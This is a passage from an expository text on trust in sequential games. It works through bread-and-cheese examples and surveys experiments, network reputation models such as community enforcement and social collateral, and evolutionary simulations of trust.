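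| Who or what decided the outcome | Did a second person's payoff depend on it? | First movers | Average threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | No | 25 | 37% |
| Chance | Yes | 29 | 32% |
| The second mover | Yes | 31 | 54% |

The payoffs in the last two rows are identical, but people demanded much better odds when another person could cheat them than when an urn could produce the same loss. Bohnet and Zeckhauser call the cause betrayal aversion. If the hurt of being cheated lowers a first mover's payoff by an extra *k*, the trust threshold becomes (P − S + *k*)/(R − S + *k*). In the bread and cheese game, a *k* of 1 raises it from one third to one half. In the Harvard game, a risk-neutral person with a threshold of 54 per cent would have a *k* of nearly 4 dollars, about twice the money she stood to lose.

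Dunning and colleagues found almost the opposite. In their earlier game, a participant could keep 5 dollars or give it to a partner, who then had 20 and could return 10 or nothing. Participants stated the lowest chance of doubling their money that they would accept in a lottery, and estimated the chance that their partner would return the 10. Judging by these answers, 30 per cent should have trusted their partner, but 64 per cent did so in one study and 56 per cent in another. Trusting was usually profitable, since 79 and 90 per cent of partners returned the money.

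Dunning and colleagues favour the explanation that people trust because they feel they ought to, since refusing would insult the partner. When the partner had to toss a coin to decide whether to return the money, the share who trusted fell from 67 to 44 per cent, although the coin gave slightly better odds than people expected from a partner who could choose. Feeling tense or guilty about withholding the money predicted trust better than expecting it back did, and 41 per cent of those who trusted said they did not want to or were unsure. How betrayed people expected to feel did not affect their choice.

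The two findings may both be right, because the experiments asked people to make different choices. People who state the minimum odds they would accept from a room full of unknown partners insult nobody, so a dislike of betrayal can affect their answers. Withholding money from one particular partner is more like a snub, which people may want to avoid. The stronger motive in a sequential prisoner's dilemma presumably depends on how personal the choice feels, and neither motive is the expectation that Coleman's rule describes.

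First movers' expectations matter to second movers. Bacharach and colleagues had first movers state how confident they were that their partner would honour their trust, and had second movers guess this confidence after receiving some evidence about it. Second movers who thought the first mover was confident were more likely to honour the trust. This goes against Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's theory, in which a gift looks kinder, and deserves more in return, if the giver expected nothing. A first mover who can convey real confidence may therefore be more likely to have their trust honoured than one who seems to be gambling.

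In their review *Trust Games and Beyond* (2019), Carlos Alós-Ferrer and Federica Farolfi warn against treating the amount a first mover sends as a measure of trust alone, since it also reflects attitudes to risk and to other people's payoffs. The same caution applies to the sequential prisoner's dilemma, where the second mover can also choose after a defection, and this gives the first mover another reason to defect.

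### Trust and assurance

Toshio Yamagishi distinguished trust, which is expecting someone to cooperate because of their character and goodwill, from assurance, which is expecting it because they would not benefit from cheating. If Omar has already left his cheese with a neighbour who will deliver it when the bread arrives, Nora can rely on him without thinking him honest. ("Assurance" has a different sense in "assurance game", the name for games like the stag hunt.) A one-shot game with a stranger can only involve trust, while first movers in the repeated games of the last section also had a good deal of assurance.

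One way to get assurance is to stay with one partner. Yamagishi and colleagues summarise earlier experiments in Japan and the United States in which people who trusted others less in general were more likely to commit to a partner who had proved reliable, even when this meant giving up better offers.

To study how trust develops separately from cooperation, Yamagishi's group built a game in which players choose how much to depend on each other. In each round, both players get 10 coins and decide how many to entrust to the partner. Each then decides whether to return the partner's coins, which doubles them, or keep them undoubled. A player who entrusts *n* coins gains *n* if they come back and loses *n* if they don't, so by Coleman's rule she should entrust them only if the chance of getting them back is above one half, however many coins are at stake. A risk-neutral player should therefore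 entrust all 10 or none. Entrusting only some of them is a sign of caution, and a player who entrusts just a few can still return everything she receives while risking little of her own.

In a Japanese experiment, participants first played 24 rounds with changing partners while a computer randomly chose how many coins they entrusted, and they returned the coins 40 per cent of the time. They then played 36 rounds with one partner. The 52 people for whom the computer still chose the number returned the coins 66 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for the 98 who chose it themselves, a difference just short of the usual level of statistical significance. Among 60 Americans the gap was much wider, with rates of 58 and 90 per cent. Yamagishi and colleagues conclude that cooperation leads to trust rather than the other way round, because players can begin by returning what they receive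 and entrust more as their partner proves reliable.

By Yamagishi's own distinction, though, much of this is assurance, because a player who keeps the coins can expect to receive fewer in the next round. When partners changed every round, the advantage nearly disappeared. Americans then entrusted 6.8 coins on average and got them back 53 per cent of the time, while Japanese players entrusted 5.1 and got them back 47 per cent. These rates are just above and just below the threshold of one half, so the Americans' greater trust in strangers was about as justified as the Japanese players' caution.

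### Do the games predict what people do elsewhere?

One way to check whether the game measures trust is to compare how people play with their survey answers. Ashraf and colleagues asked participants which groups of strangers they would trust not to cheat them. Participants who named at least one group sent no more money as first movers than those who named none, but as second movers they returned a share 5 to 9 percentage points larger. Edward Glaeser and colleagues found the same pattern among Harvard students in a 2000 study. People who say they trust others may be reporting their own trustworthiness.

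*Using Experimental Economics to Measure Social Capital and Predict Financial Decisions* (Dean Karlan, 2005) tests whether choices in the trust game predict loan repayment. The participants belonged to a microfinance programme in Peru, which makes small loans to poor people and relies heavily on members' ties to one another for repayment. Karlan had them play the game and checked their repayment records a year later. Those who had returned more as second movers were less likely to default. Those who had sent more as first movers were no better at repaying and, if anything, had more trouble with their loans and saved less. Karlan suggests that sending money in the game may measure a taste for gambling.

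The result is good evidence that returning money to a partner reflects a lasting trait, though repaying a lender closely resembles the second mover's task. It is less conclusive about first movers. Borrowers already have the money, so their repayment records can't show whether they are good at deciding whom to rely on. A fairer test would follow the first movers' own lending or their choice of business partners.

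In *Cognitive skills affect economic preferences, strategic behavior, and job attachment* (2009), Stephen Burks and colleagues had about 1,000 trainee truck drivers at an American company play the sequential prisoner's dilemma and take reasoning tests. Trainees with higher scores predicted other people's choices more accurately, and as second movers they responded more differently to partners who had cooperated and partners who had not. They were also more likely to stay in the job long enough to avoid a large penalty for leaving early. Returning cooperation may thus depend partly on understanding the situation as well as on goodwill. Because test scores predicted who stayed, the study does not show that trainees who repay a first mover's trust also keep their commitments to an employer.

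## How can a social network make it rational to trust?

If Omar were a stranger and they played only once, Nora could rely only on her guess about his character. But Omar is her neighbour, and he deals with other people in the village. If he cheats her, she can refuse to swap with him again, and so can anyone she tells. If he has cheated others, she may have heard about it. Sociologists call such ties embeddedness. Barrera and Buskens, in *Third Party Effects*, distinguish the chance that the same two people will meet again (dyadic embeddedness) from their ties to the people around them (network embeddedness). Both can make it sensible for Nora to deliver her bread even if Omar cares only about his own payoff.

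### Two neighbours who seldom meet

In the earlier repeated game, Nora and Omar could swap every week. Suppose now that Nora bakes only occasionally, so that they can swap in any given week with probability *p*. As before, δ is the probability that another week follows. In weeks without a swap, Omar's payoff does not depend on whether he has cheated.

Nora moves first, and she stops delivering for good if Omar ever takes her bread and keeps his cheese. By cheating, he gains T − R at once and then gets P instead of R at every later swap. The number of later swaps he can expect is *p*δ/(1 − δ), so he returns her cooperation if

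*p*δ(R − P)/(1 − δ) ≥ T − R, or δ ≥ (T − R)/[(T − R) + *p*(R − P)].

With the bread and cheese payoffs, T − R and R − P are both 2, and the condition becomes δ ≥ 1/(1 + *p*). If the neighbours swap every week, the threshold is one half, as in the earlier game. If *p* is 0.1, the threshold is 0.91, so Omar must expect at least ten more weeks on average.

Omar stays honest if he expects at least one more swap that he would lose by cheating. When the two of them rarely meet, he has to wait a long time for that swap. A network can shorten the wait by giving him other swaps that he would also lose by cheating.

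Nora needs no such incentive because, as in the weekly game, she can never get 5 by keeping her bread. In the simultaneous game, the same formula has to hold for both of them, because either could cheat a partner who cooperates.

### A third neighbour

Petra also bakes, and she too delivers before Omar does. In any week, Omar can swap with Nora with probability 0.1 or with Petra with probability 0.5, but never with both. If he cheats either of them, both stop delivering. Cheating Nora still gains him 2, but he now loses 2 at every later swap with either woman, so the condition is

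δ ≥ 1/(1 + 0.1 + 0.5), or about 0.63.

Omar now has to expect only 1.7 more weeks instead of ten. If Petra hears of a defection only half the time, half of her swaps count, and the threshold for δ is 1/(1 + 0.1 + 0.25), or 0.74. When she hears nothing, Omar still deals honestly with her, because her swaps alone keep him honest when δ is above 0.67.

Petra loses nothing by refusing to deal with a cheat if she expects him to cheat her too. If she thought he would treat her as he always had, she would do better to keep swapping with him. The threat to stop dealing with cheats therefore depends on a shared understanding in the village that someone who has cheated one neighbour will cheat others.

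In the sequential game, the network has to deter only the second mover from cheating. Suppose a visitor who will never return wants to swap with Omar. In the simultaneous game, she has nothing to lose by cheating him, so he keeps his cheese and the swap fails. In the sequential game, she can deliver first, and if Petra would hear about any cheating, Omar delivers in return whenever δ is at least 0.67.

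Acemoglu and Ozdaglar (2009) analyse the simultaneous version in *Cooperation and Trust in Networks*, a lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare. Their payoffs are different, but T − R again equals R − P, so the thresholds are the same. They are 1/(1 + *p*) for two people who deal in isolation, and 1/(1 + the sum of a player's meeting probabilities) when everyone sees every dealing. In that case, if Nora and Omar each deal with Petra often enough to be reliable towards her, they can also rely on each other, however rarely they meet.

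In the lecture's model, a player can meet two partners on the same day, but the formula leaves out the possibility of cheating both at once. Cheating both would double the gain without adding to the later losses. With meeting probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5, the threshold would be 2/2.6, or 0.77. Omar can't do this in the example above because he never swaps with both women in the same week.

### News that travels faster than the cheat

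The sociologists Werner Raub and Jeroen Weesie built the first well-known model of this kind in 1990, for the simultaneous prisoner's dilemma. *Reputation Effects in Social Networks Do Not Promote Cooperation* (Corten, Rosenkranz and colleagues, 2016) restates it for the laboratory. Each player plays separate games with several partners and stops cooperating with any partner known to have defected. In "atomized" interactions, players know only what happened in their own games, while in "embedded" ones they also know what happened in everybody else's.

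In the version by Corten and colleagues, six people each meet two of the other five in every round, so any pair meets with probability 0.4. Payoffs are T = 60, R = 40, P = 20 and S = 0, so a defector's gain again equals the loss at each later meeting. With atomized interactions, the threshold is 1/1.4, or about 0.71. With embedded interactions, it is 0.5, the same as for two people who meet in every round, because every partner will defect against a player who defects now, starting in the next round.

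If all six met one another in every round, the two thresholds would be equal, because every victim would already know from experience what gossip could tell her. Gossip helps only when it reaches people before the cheat does. For the same reason, it helps to concentrate dealings on a few partners. Acemoglu and Ozdaglar place players on a large circle, where each meets one of two neighbours at a time and news never arrives in time to matter. Their threshold is two thirds. With three neighbours instead of two, the atomized formula gives three quarters (the lecture gives about eight ninths, which seems to be a slip).

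Raub and Weesie also allowed for news that arrives late. Suppose Petra always hears what Omar did to Nora, but a week late. If Omar meets Petra during that week, he can cheat her too, since she will soon stop trusting him anyway. The threshold is then 0.74, so a week's delay weakens the threat about as much as losing half the gossip.

### Control and learning

So far Omar has been honest because of what would happen next, but Nora can also learn through a network what he did in the past. *Social Networks and Trust* (Buskens, 2002) separates two explanations of trust: control, where the second mover behaves well because others could punish him, and learning, where the first mover trusts because she has heard that he behaved well before. Corten and colleagues point out that learning doesn't require anybody to care about the future. Yamagishi's term for what Nora gets from control is assurance,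 while learning can give her what he calls trust.

Suppose Nora will deal with Omar only once, nobody else will learn what he does, and she believes that 30 per cent of people in his position are reciprocators. This is below the trust threshold of one third, so she keeps her bread. Then Petra mentions that Omar once gave her cheese after she had delivered. If a selfish person in his position would have done so one time in four, Nora should now put the chance that he is a reciprocator at 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7 × 0.25), or 63 per cent. This is above the threshold, so she should deliver.

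Now suppose that Omar had so many future swaps with Petra to lose that even a selfish person would have given her the cheese. Nora then learns nothing about his character from Petra's story, and her estimate stays at 30 per cent. Strong control makes good behaviour less informative, so Omar's reputation among close neighbours is a poor guide to how he will treat someone outside their circle.

Control can only encourage trust, but learning can also destroy it, because the news may be bad. In the control models above, the first mover's potential loss, P − S, does not affect the condition for trust, because Omar is certain to return cooperation if he has enough to lose. When Nora is learning about him, she remains unsure, so the loss matters. Control also depends on whom Nora can tell about Omar, while learning depends on who can tell her about him. A newcomer who hears the village gossip but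 whom nobody listens to can therefore choose her partners well but can't threaten them with a bad reputation.

Buskens modelled control and learning separately, using a game-theoretic model of sanctions for control and a probabilistic model of how information spreads for learning. Both are based on the trust game, which is sequential. In the control model, which he developed with Weesie in *Cooperation via Social Networks* (2000), one trustee (the second mover) deals with several trustors (first movers), who may pass news about him to each other. In this model, trust is easier in dense networks, where many trustors talk to each other, and, within a network, for trustors who can pass news to many others.

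Suppose five bakers in a village each swap with Omar with probability 0.1 a week. If every baker tells the other four how Omar treated her, he is honest with all of them when δ is at least 1/1.5, or 0.67. If each tells only two others, the threshold is 1/1.3, or 0.77. If δ is 0.8, a baker who can tell two others can trust Omar, but a baker who can tell only one cannot, because her threshold is 0.83. Omar may therefore be reliable towards one neighbour and not towards another, even though his character is the same.

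Shared contacts partly make up for unreliable gossip. In the example of Nora and Petra, if each piece of news gets through a link only half the time, Petra has a 50 per cent chance of hearing Nora's news directly. If they both know Quentin, the news can also reach Petra through him, with probability 0.5 × 0.5. Her chance of hearing it from at least one of them is then 62.5 per cent.

| After Omar cheats Nora | Lowest δ at which he stays honest |
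|---|---|
| Only Nora stops delivering | 0.91 |
| Petra also stops, if she hears, which happens half the time | 0.74 |
| Petra always hears, but a week late | 0.74 |
| Petra may hear from Nora or through Quentin | 0.71 |
| Petra always hears at once | 0.63 |

If false rumours sometimes make Petra stop trusting Omar even when he has been honest, he has less to gain from staying honest. Most of these models leave this out by assuming that any news that arrives is true.

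### When people know only their own history

The economist Michihiro Kandori asked whether cooperation could survive without gossip. In *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992), members of a community meet in random pairs to play the simultaneous prisoner's dilemma. Pei (2023), in *Community Enforcement*, describes the hardest case, in which players know what happened in their own past games but not who their partner is or what happened in other pairs, so it seems that a defector could go unidentified.

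Kandori's solution is contagion. Everyone cooperates until they see a defection, and then defects against everybody. The victim of one defection defects against an innocent stranger, who does the same to others, and eventually someone defects against the person who started it.

Suppose four neighbours swap bread and cheese in random pairs each week, choosing simultaneously. Omar defects against the woman he meets. The next week he meets her again with probability one third, and both defect. Otherwise each of them defects against one of the other two, and from then on all four defect. Omar can exploit two people before cooperation collapses, and he gains by doing so if δ is below 0.69. The threshold is 0.74 with six neighbours and 0.5 for two people who always meet each other.

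The required δ rises slowly with community size because the number of defectors roughly doubles each week at first. In a community of a hundred, almost half are defecting after six weeks. But Wolitzky (2022) notes in *Cooperation in Repeated Games, Communities, and Networks* that for any fixed δ, a large enough community can't sustain cooperation this way. If people also tell a few others what they have seen, defection spreads faster and the required δ falls.

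Under this arrangement, a single defection, even an accidental one, ends cooperation for everybody. It is also unclear why victims should spread the defection. Someone who sees a defection in the first week can infer that almost everyone else is still cooperating. By continuing to cooperate, she slows the collapse and can benefit from others' cooperation for longer. According to Pei, Kandori's result requires the loss from cooperating with a defector to be big enough to outweigh this benefit. In large communities, it would have to be implausibly big.

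Glenn Ellison solved much of this problem in 1994 by adding an amnesty. After each round, everyone sees the same random signal, such as a lottery number, and with some fixed probability it triggers a return to cooperation. The punishment can then be severe enough to deter the first defection but mild enough that victims are willing to carry it out. Ellison also showed that very patient players can sustain cooperation without the signal, by treating the game as several separate games played in turn. At least in the version with the signal, occasional accidental defections no longer end cooperation permanently. People who always defect are harder to deal with, because after an amnesty a player may still suspect that many of the others will never cooperate.

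Ellison's argument relies on both players being tempted to defect in the simultaneous game. A victim who defects against the next stranger earns T if that stranger cooperates. In the sequential game, if Nora always moves first, she gains nothing by defecting against an honest partner. After Omar cheats her, the partner she meets the next week is probably honest, and she would get 3 by delivering her bread but only 1 by keeping it. She therefore delivers, and Omar escapes punishment. Pei makes this point with buyers and sellers, where only the seller gains by cheating.

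Deb and González-Díaz (2019) found a way to make contagion work in such one-sided games too. As Pei explains, cheated buyers keep buying through a long first phase and only then start refusing. By that time, a buyer who saw someone cheat early expects cheating to have spread so far that refusing is in her own interest. The scheme needs a large community and very patient players, and it seems too complicated for a village to arrive at. Without names or gossip, then, contagion is much easier to sustain between people who choose simultaneously than between people who choose in turn.

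Kandori's other main result, which is more practical, is that any outcome that benefits everyone becomes possible if each person has a label, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence, that the community updates by fixed rules. Nobody has to know a partner's whole history. Wolitzky gives the example of the law merchants, who were private judges at medieval European fairs. Before a trader accepted a written promise to pay at the next fair, he asked the judge whether the other man had any unpaid promises on record. The judge could replace the gossip of a whole community, provided that the traders could trust him not to take bribes.

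### Friendship as collateral

In the models so far, Petra punishes Omar by giving up on him. But he might offer her a share of what he took if she overlooks it, and both might be better off. In *Trust and Social Collateral*, Karlan, Mobius and colleagues (2009) asked how much one person can safely lend another when people can make such side deals.

In their sequential game, Omar wants to borrow something from Nora that he could sell, such as a cart. He proposes who would pay how much to whom if he failed to return it, and everyone involved accepts or refuses. If all accept, Nora lends him the cart, and he returns it or keeps it. If he keeps it, each person decides whether to make the payment they promised, and anyone who doesn't pay loses their friendship with the person they owed. Every friendship has a fixed value, which may reflect the pleasure of the friendship or the worth of future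 dealings.

Suppose that Omar's friendship with Nora is worth 2, his friendship with Petra 3, and Petra's with Nora 4. Without Petra, Nora could safely lend him a cart worth up to 2, because he would rather keep a more valuable cart than her friendship. With Petra's backing, the limit is 5. If Omar keeps a cart worth 5, he owes 2 to Nora and 3 to Petra, and Petra owes 3 to Nora. He pays Petra because her friendship is worth 3 to him, and she passes the money on because Nora's friendship is worth 4 to her.

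Petra adds only 3, the value of the weaker friendship on the path through her. If Nora and Omar weren't friends but had two friends in common, each common friend would add the value of the weaker friendship on their own path. In larger networks, the limit is the most that could flow from borrower to lender if every friendship were a pipe whose capacity is its value. Mathematicians call this the maximum flow.

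Petra needs a tie to Nora because otherwise she and Omar could make a side deal. Suppose Omar has a cousin who doesn't know Nora, and whose friendship is worth more to him than the cart. He could promise Nora that his cousin will be angry if he doesn't return the cart. But Omar and his cousin could agree to sell it and share the money, and then the cousin would have no reason to be angry. A third party protects the lender only up to the value of the third party's own relationship with the lender. Karlan and colleagues see two relationships serving as collateral in Coleman's story of the Norwegian shipowner, the owner's with Hambros and Hambros's with the bank in Amsterdam.

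Karlan and colleagues tested the model by surveying 299 households in two poor neighbourhoods in the north of Lima in 2005. Heads of household and their spouses named up to ten people in the community with whom they spent the most time, and said which of these people had lent them money in the past year. The survey recorded 254 such loans, averaging about 23 dollars, and 46 per cent of households had borrowed in this way. The researchers measured the strength of a tie by how much time the two people spent together.

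One more path of medium strength to a particular friend multiplied the likelihood of borrowing from that friend by about 1.4, and one more strong path multiplied it by 2.7. Weak paths made no clear difference. Indirect paths, through a common friend, also mattered. The estimates suggest that a strong one had about 60 per cent of the effect of a strong direct tie, although the difference was not statistically significant.

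The evidence for the weakest-link rule is weaker. Karlan and colleagues found that a path with one weak and one stronger tie counted for no more than a path with two weak ties, as the rule implies. But the margin of error is wide enough that the extra effect could be as large as that of a medium path. The researchers also acknowledge that borrowing from each other may lead people to spend more time together. The data are strong evidence that people borrow from those with whom they share friends, but weaker evidence that they do so because borrowers fear losing those friends.

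### Closed and open networks

Suppose every friendship is worth 1. Omar could have four friends who don't know each other, or two friends who are also friends with each other. In the first network, which is open, he can borrow something worth 1 from any of the four. In the second, which is closed, he can borrow something worth 2 from either friend, because each can vouch for him to the other.

Sociologists had long disagreed about whether closed or open networks are better. Coleman argued for closed networks, citing New York diamond dealers, who hand each other valuable stones for inspection and would lose family, religious and community ties if they stole any. Mark Granovetter and Ronald Burt argued for open ones, because acquaintances in different circles hear of different jobs and ideas. Both can be right in the model by Karlan and colleagues, where closed networks are better when people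 mostly exchange valuable things, and open ones are better when they mostly exchange small favours.

Acemoglu and Ozdaglar add that a closed network also supports cooperation by leaving defectors without good partners elsewhere. In their simultaneous game, members of a group learn at once if one of them defects, but outsiders do not. A defector can leave and deal with outsiders, who expect to be cheated and cheat in turn. Cooperation in the group needs a δ of at least 0.5 if these outside dealings are worth nothing, and at least 0.75 if they are worth almost as much as dealings inside the group.

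Their example is the Indian diamond trade, where a poorer subcaste, the Kathiawaris, gradually overtook the longer-established Marwaris and Palanpuris. The Kathiawaris depended on one another for referrals and support, so expulsion would have ruined a dealer. The other two groups had built their own ties to Antwerp, so a dealer who cheated his own community had less to lose. More connections therefore do not always make someone more trustworthy, because some of them let him escape the people who might punish him.

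A player's position in the network also affects how much she has reason to contribute. Wolitzky describes a simultaneous game in which each player's effort benefits everyone, but only her neighbours in the network can see it. If someone stops contributing, her neighbours stop in response, then their neighbours do, and so on through the network. A central player is close to many others, so she would lose their efforts sooner than a player at the edge would. The network can therefore sustain a higher contribution from her.

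### Paying for the network

In the models so far, the network is given. In *Strategic Network Formation, Games on Networks, and Trust*, Raub, Frey and Buskens (2014) let the players decide whether to build one. Their game is a repeated, and therefore sequential, trust game with one trustee and two trustors. In every round the trustee deals with both trustors, one after the other. Before the game starts, the players can pay for a link between the trustors, such as a buyers' association that keeps track of a seller's conduct. Without the link, each trustor knows only how the trustee has treated her.

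With the bread and cheese payoffs, Omar is honest without the link if δ is at least one half, as in the weekly game. With the link he has twice as many swaps to lose, so the threshold falls to (T − R)/[(T − P) + (R − P)], or one third. The link is worth having only if δ is between one third and one half. Above one half, Nora and Petra can each rely on Omar without the link, and below one third he would cheat even if both of them heard about it.

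If δ is 0.4, everyone gets 1 per swap without the link, because nobody delivers, and 3 with it. Nora and Petra each gain 2 in every round, or 2/(1 − 0.4) = 3.3 over the whole game, and Omar, who swaps with both, gains 6.7. These gains are the most that each would pay for the link.

Omar would therefore be willing to pay for Nora and Petra to be able to exchange information about him, although neither of them can harm him by cheating. Raub and colleagues interpret paying for this as a commitment. It serves the same purpose as leaving his cheese with another neighbour on condition that the bread arrives, except that Omar could still cheat but would lose more by doing so.

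Whether the network forms can depend on who pays for the link. Suppose Petra doesn't much like cheese and gains only 0.5 per swap, or 0.8 over the whole game. If she and Nora must split the cost equally and either can refuse, they will not set up a link that costs more than 1.7, even though Nora alone would gain twice that. The link is worth up to 6.7 to Omar, so a more expensive one could still be set up if he can pay.

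These conclusions assume that people play the trusting equilibrium whenever there is one, although never delivering is also an equilibrium, with or without the link. Nora's own risks don't affect any of the thresholds, although people in experiments trust less readily when they have more to lose. Raub and colleagues suggest that real first movers are unsure what kind of person the second mover is. In a related model with a fixed number of rounds, trustors face this uncertainty and can use the link to learn about the trustee as well as to control him. In this model too, people pay for the link when the trust problem is neither too small nor too large.

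## What do simulations of sequential games on networks show?

In the models of the last section, Omar stays honest because he can foresee what he would lose by cheating. An evolutionary simulation doesn't require this foresight. The researcher gives each simulated player, or agent, a fixed rule such as "always cooperate" or "do what the first mover did". The agents play and collect payoffs, and the rules that earn more become more common. After thousands of rounds, the researcher checks whether any agents still trust others or repay trust.

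Successful rules can spread by replacement or by copying. In replacement, some agents die after each round, and newcomers take over the rules of agents who earned a lot. In copying, an agent compares its payoff with another agent's and may adopt the other's rule. The usual formula makes the probability of copying

1/(1 + exp[(own payoff − other's payoff)/K]),

where K measures noise. If K is 0.1, an agent copies someone who earned 0.2 more 88 per cent of the time, and someone who earned 0.2 less 12 per cent of the time. If K is 10, both figures are close to 50 per cent.

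If any agent can meet and copy any other, trust dies out. Second movers who cheat earn more than those who repay, so cheating spreads. Once the share of honest second movers falls below the trust threshold, first movers who withhold trust earn more than those who give it, so trusting first movers disappear. Second movers then have nothing to repay, so honest and dishonest ones earn the same and their shares drift at random. A network can interrupt this process by changing who plays with whom or who copies whom.

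### Agents with address books

In 2003, Ahn, Chavalarias and Lazar proposed a simulation of the sequential prisoner's dilemma in which agents remember partners who cooperated. Chavalarias worked out the mathematics in *Modeling Endogenous Social Networks* (2005) and later revised the paper as *Emergence of cooperation, selection of interactions and network formation*. The payoffs are T = 1, S = 0 and, in all the runs, R = 1 − P, so a higher P makes cooperation less attractive.

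Every agent moves first once per round. It keeps an address book of the second movers that have cooperated with it. With probability 1 − *e* it picks a partner from the book, and with probability *e*, or if the book is empty, the computer assigns it a random partner. Second movers have to answer everyone who picks them, so an agent may move second many times in a round or not at all.

| Type | First move to a random partner | First move to someone in the book | Answer as second mover |
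|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | Cooperates | Picks any name and cooperates | Always cooperates |
| Reciprocator | Cooperates if it pays | Picks any name and cooperates | Copies the first mover |
| Selfish | Cooperates if it pays | Looks for an altruist and defects; if it knows only reciprocators, cooperates with one | Always defects |

The agents know how common each type is, so they can work out whether cooperating with a stranger gives a higher expected payoff. The condition is the trust threshold, corrected for altruists, who cooperate even after a defection. A first mover gets 1 − P more from an altruist than from a selfish partner, whether it cooperates or defects. The choice therefore doesn't depend on the share of altruists, and cooperating is better if the share of reciprocators is above P/(1 − P).

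The 2005 paper states this condition, but its formula for the payoff from defecting treats reciprocators as if they would cooperate with a defector. By that formula, cooperating first would never give a higher payoff than defecting when R is 1 − P. The later version corrects the formula and gives a condition for any R. The two conditions are the same when R is 1 − P, so the error does not affect the simulations.

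After each round, every agent has a 1 per cent chance of dying, so agents live for 100 rounds on average. A new agent with an empty book replaces each one that dies. The new agent copies the type of an existing agent, chosen with a probability proportional to that agent's total payoff in the round.

### Why altruists last

As long as reciprocators are below the threshold, both they and selfish agents defect against strangers. Only altruists cooperate with a defector, so the address books of reciprocators and selfish agents contain only altruists. Altruists cooperate with strangers, so their address books contain both altruists and reciprocators. Everyone therefore seeks out altruists, and nobody seeks out selfish agents.

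Suppose that 10 per cent of agents are altruists, 10 per cent are reciprocators and 80 per cent are selfish, with P = 0.3 and *e* = 0.3. An altruist then answers about 6.4 first movers per round, of whom only one cooperates with it, while a selfish agent answers about one first mover every three rounds. Chavalarias's formulas give average payoffs per round of 1.21 for altruists, 0.93 for reciprocators and 0.90 for selfish agents, so altruists become more common. Chavalarias describes this as success through popularity, whereas most other models explain cooperation by cliques, in which cooperators deal mainly with one another.

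The result depends heavily on S, the payoff for being cheated. Since S is 0 and payoffs add up, an altruist loses nothing by answering five cheats in a round. If S were −0.06, the game would still be a prisoner's dilemma, but the altruist's average payoff would fall to 0.87, less than a selfish agent's. Adding the same amount to every payoff also matters here, though it doesn't in many simulations, because some agents play many more games than others.

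In a run with the starting shares above, the selfish agents died out, and the remaining altruists and reciprocators always cooperated. Ten repetitions gave similar results. The 2005 paper gives the population as 500 in the text and 1,000 in a caption, while the later version gives 500 in both places.

In another run, *e* was 0.7, so agents met strangers most of the time, and P was 0.25 (a caption in the 2005 paper has 0.2). The population of 1,000 started with 80 per cent selfish agents, 19 per cent reciprocators and 1 per cent altruists. After 25,000 rounds, or about 250 lifetimes, all three types remained. Their shares cycled around the mathematically calculated mixture of 26 per cent altruists, 23 per cent reciprocators and 51 per cent selfish agents. In a smaller network of 100 agents with the same settings, the ten most sought-after agents were all altruists. The ten whose books held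 the most sought-after names were all selfish agents or reciprocators.

Stable mixtures of this kind occur roughly where P = 0.5 − 0.35*e*, so the more often agents meet strangers, the weaker the dilemma has to be. In the later version, which also varies how long agents live, cooperation disappears if they live for two rounds on average but survives if they live for ten.

Chavalarias also asks how cooperation could begin among selfish agents. A few altruists can't spread on their own, because hardly anybody returns their cooperation. A few reciprocators behave exactly like selfish agents, so their share drifts by chance, and altruists can spread only once that share is high enough. The run with 19 per cent reciprocators starts after this drift, even though a single reciprocator among 1,000 agents would reach 19 per cent only about once in 190 attempts.

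### Refusing and leaving partners

Chavalarias's agents cannot refuse a partner, but Macy and Skvoretz (1998), in *The Evolution of Trust and Cooperation between Strangers*, simulated a one-shot prisoner's dilemma that players could decline to play. Their agents could evolve rules for judging from outward signs whether a stranger would cooperate. Trust between strangers did evolve, depending on the payoff for declining and on how embedded the agents' interactions were. The rules emerged among neighbours first and then spread to outsiders. A related model, *Evolution of cooperation with strangers 1.3.0*, also produces cooperation when agents can withdraw and learn which symbols indicate a trustworthy opponent. Declining to play is much like withholding trust, except that either player can do it.

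These agents follow rules that their designers thought plausible. *Trust and Partner Selection in Social Networks* (Boero, Bravo and Squazzoni, 2010) instead based its agents on an experiment in which 108 students in Brescia and Turin played the investment game for ten rounds with changing partners. Both players started each round with 10 units. For 105 of the students, the researchers estimated three numbers: how much the student tended to invest, how strongly the last result changed this, and what share of their holdings they returned as second mover. Each simulated agent then used one student's three numbers.

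The researchers placed the agents in fixed pairs, in a network where every agent was linked to every other, in a "small world" of local groups with a few distant links, and in a scale-free network, where a few agents (the hubs) have very many links. Average investments and returns did not differ significantly from those in the experiment.

In other versions, agents could leave a partner who had returned less than they got the round before. Under one rule, agents got a new partner only if they had none left. Under the other, one of the two separated agents always got a new partner, which kept the number of links constant. The table's figures for these versions are from rounds 21 to 30. The last column shows the correlation between what agents earned and the share they returned.

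| Version | Average invested | Average returned | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment | 3.48 | 2.79 | – |
| Random partners | 3.57 | 2.76 | −0.91 |
| Fixed pairs | 3.65 | 2.91 | −0.85 |
| Fixed scale-free network | 3.61 | 2.80 | −0.69 |
| Agents can leave; new partner only if isolated | 3.68 | 2.96 | −0.66 |
| Agents can leave; link always replaced, starting from pairs | 4.63 | 5.58 | 0.95 |
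| Agents can leave; link always replaced, starting from ten partners each | 4.49 | 5.02 | 0.97 |

Letting agents leave their partners helped only when a new link always replaced the old one. In that case, investing became profitable, and the agents who returned the most earned the most because they ended up with the most partners.

Each agent in these simulations returned a fixed share, so none became more honest. The averages rose mainly because more of the dealings involved generous agents. The fixed share also helps explain why static networks changed so little, since an agent could not behave better towards a partner it would meet again. Popular agents profited almost automatically, as Chavalarias's altruists did, because every dealing gave both players 10 new units. The researchers also had to invent the rules for leaving, because the experiment had not let anyone leave.

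### How much does the shape of the network matter?

Kumar, Capraro and Perc (2020), in *The evolution of trust and trustworthiness*, tested whether the shape of a fixed network is enough to sustain trust. Each agent had one rule for whether to trust as first mover and another for whether to repay as second mover, and agents copied both rules together. First movers who trusted sent a fixed part of their money, which was tripled, as is usual in experiments. Second movers who repaid returned a fixed share of the tripled amount.

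When any of the 500 agents could meet any other, trust disappeared after about 40 steps if first movers sent everything and honest partners returned half. About 85 per cent of agents then neither trusted nor repaid, and the other 15 per cent would have repaid if anyone had trusted them. Results were almost the same on random networks and on three kinds of lattice (regular grids where every agent has the same number of neighbours). They were also the same on scale-free networks if agents compared average payoffs per link.

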